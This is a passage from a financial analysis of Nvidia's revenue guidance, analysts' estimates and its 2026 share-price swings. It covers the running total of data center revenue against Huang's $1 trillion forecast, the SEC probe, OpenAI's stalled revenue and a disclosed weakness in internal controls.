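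Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called the forecast stunning and said it could prove conservative if suppliers expanded faster than expected. Something similar had happened by November, when Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 growth outlook to about 75%. Management credited rising demand and more support from suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

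The increase was larger than five percentage points suggest. With $130 billion forecast for the quarter to January, fiscal 2027 revenue would be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would take it to about $741 billion the following year. That is some $45 billion more than the August guidance implied. Roughly half comes from faster growth and half from the higher starting point. (Fiscal 2027 also has an extra week, so growth of 75% means that average weekly sales would rise by 78%.)

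### The running total

The simplest way to check Huang's forecast is to add up three fiscal years. The table shows the total under the August guidance and under the November guidance, then narrows the count to bring it closer to what Huang forecast.

| Measure, in billions | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, August guidance | $215.9 | about $410 | about $695 | about $1,320 |
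| Total revenue, November guidance | $215.9 | $424 | $741 | $1,381 |
| Data center revenue only | $194 | $393 | $689 | $1,276 |
| Without Hopper and standalone CPUs | $184 | $373 | $649 | $1,206 |

The $1.3 trillion or more in the top two rows includes everything Nvidia sells, such as graphics cards for games, so it isn't comparable with the $1 trillion. The third row assumes that data centers keep bringing in 93% of revenue. The last row subtracts about $10 billion for Hopper in fiscal 2026 and $20 billion for standalone CPUs in fiscal 2027. It also subtracts $40 billion for standalone CPUs in fiscal 2028, since Kress expects CPU revenue to more than double that year.

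Even the last row includes sales that Huang excluded. Switching from Nvidia's fiscal years to his calendar years would remove roughly another $50 billion, mostly because January 2028 would drop out. That leaves about $150 billion of room for Groq-based racks, Rubin Ultra and networking equipment that Nvidia sells separately. Rubin Ultra could conceivably use up much of this if customers switch to it quickly in late 2027. The forecast might then fail on its strictest reading even though Nvidia had sold far more than investors expected in March. Nobody outside the company could tell, since it doesn't publish revenue by chip family.

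Most of these totals are still guidance. Nvidia had reported $510 billion of total revenue by 25 October 2026. The other $871 billion of the November total, or 63%, is forecast revenue from a quarter that was still under way in early December and a fiscal year that begins in February 2027.

But Nvidia could fall far short of its 75% growth target and still reach roughly $1 trillion. It has already reported $466 billion of data center revenue, which leaves $534 billion for the five quarters to January 2028. That is about $107 billion a quarter, slightly less than the $107.6 billion it reported last quarter. Excluding Hopper and about $20 billion of standalone CPUs raises the required average to about $113 billion, 5% more than last quarter's data center revenue.

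This also settles how much the forecast implied for 2027, which analysts argued about in March. If Nvidia meets its guidance for January, data center revenue for fiscal 2026 and 2027 will total about $587 billion. That would leave only $413 billion of the $1 trillion for fiscal 2028, less than the $443 billion that analysts expected before Huang spoke. So the forecast contained no good news about 2027, because Nvidia sold so much more in 2026 than it had indicated. The company gave its first real news about 2027 in its August guidance.

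### How estimates for fiscal 2028 caught up

Analysts raised their estimates of fiscal 2028 revenue by 19% in five months, from about $480 billion in late March to about $570 billion in late August, before they heard the new guidance. This was a much larger increase than in the days after the keynote.

Analysts quickly raised their estimates after the August call. By early October, according to Jadeja, 42 had raised their fiscal 2028 earnings estimates in the previous 30 days and none had lowered them. The average estimate was $15.70 a share, 23.5% higher than 90 days earlier. At the profit margins Nvidia was forecasting, earning that much would take roughly $700 billion of revenue. Analysts had therefore adopted the company's number almost exactly, as they usually do.

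C.J. Muse's note from March now looks much better, since the average estimate from 53 analysts was above the $15 a share he had suggested for 2027. He had treated that figure only as a possibility, so he deserves credit more for the idea than for a forecast, and Nvidia has yet to earn that much.

### From $4.45 trillion to $5.7 trillion, and down to $3.3 trillion

The market values for May, November and December in the table are calculated from the share price and the number of shares. The price for October is calculated from Jadeja's market value.

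| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March, day of the keynote | $183.22 | $4.45 trillion |
| 20 May | $223.47 | about $5.4 trillion |
| Early October | about $236 | $5.70 trillion |
| 20 November | $125.53 | about $3.0 trillion |
| 4 December | about $139 | about $3.3 trillion |

Between the keynote and early October the shares rose 29%, while the earnings that analysts expected for 2027 rose 47%, from $10.69 to $15.70 a share. Investors paid 17 times those earnings in March but only 15 times in October, although 2027 was by then much closer. At 17 times, the shares would have been at about $269. So investors came to expect much higher sales from Nvidia, and paid for some of the increase, but they didn't become more confident about what would happen afterwards.

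Then the shares fell for seven weeks in a row. By the close on 20 November, Nvidia had lost nearly half its market value since the October peak, a fall of about $2.7 trillion according to Ma (2026) in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*.

Huang resigned as chief executive in November and returned later that month, with Kress running the company in between. His departure makes it very hard to tell from that month's share price what investors thought of Nvidia's sales. But it can't explain the whole decline, because the shares had been falling for at least five weeks before he left.

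On the day Nvidia published its November results, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was investigating the company. That Friday, Reuters reported that the SEC was examining potential accounting issues, and the shares dropped 14% in a day. Ma adds Reuters' caution that investigations are not evidence of wrongdoing and that many close without action. Nvidia lost 23% that week, or about $900 billion, the largest weekly loss of market value on record according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026). These events make it impossible to isolate what investors thought of the 75% growth outlook.

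Lenders reacted far more calmly than shareholders. The rating agency Moody's kept Nvidia's debt at Aa1, its second-highest rating, and lowered only the outlook, from positive to stable.

By 3 December the shares had risen about 20% from their November low. They fell 7.8% the next day, to about $139. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that they fell because Nvidia was expected to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report, senators had questioned Huang the day before about the suspected diversion of chips, and OpenAI's sales had stalled.

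The news about OpenAI probably mattered most that day. AMD fell by 8% and Intel by 7% (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*), even though neither had Nvidia's trouble with its filing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. The technology analyst Luke Lango told Kiplinger (*Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*) that this challenged the assumption that demand for AI was growing exponentially. But he thought demand was more likely shifting than collapsing, because sales at OpenAI's rival Anthropic were growing well.

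OpenAI is also a large customer. Kress said in August that its existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems through 2030. At Nvidia's figures of $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, that would be worth $300 billion to $480 billion. Much of it falls after 2027, when Huang's forecast ends, so a weaker OpenAI threatens Nvidia's later sales more than the forecast.

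Interest rates had also risen. The yield on 10-year US government bonds went from 4.22% around the time of the keynote to 5.02% on 4 December, an increase that makes profits ten years away worth about 7% less. That might account for a drop of several percent in Nvidia's value, but not for most of the fall since March.

At $139, the shares cost less than nine times the $15.70 in earnings per share that analysts expected in October. If those earnings halved, the price would still be only about 18 times earnings, roughly the ratio investors paid in March for 2027 earnings that they expected to grow. Investors in December were therefore preparing for a severe drop in profits, asking for a large discount to own a company in trouble with regulators, or, most likely, doing some of both.

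Nvidia's accounts are also the only evidence that the forecast is on track. *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, put the company's value at $3.30 trillion during trading on 4 December, when the shares were down more than 9%. The next day, the newspaper reported that Nvidia had confirmed the late filing and disclosed a material weakness in its internal controls over financial reporting, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Nvidia said the weakness arose because senior management had failed to set the right tone and to report relationships as the company's code of conduct requires. None of this means that Nvidia overstated its sales, but until it files the report, the $115.8 billion figure is based on the results it announced in November.
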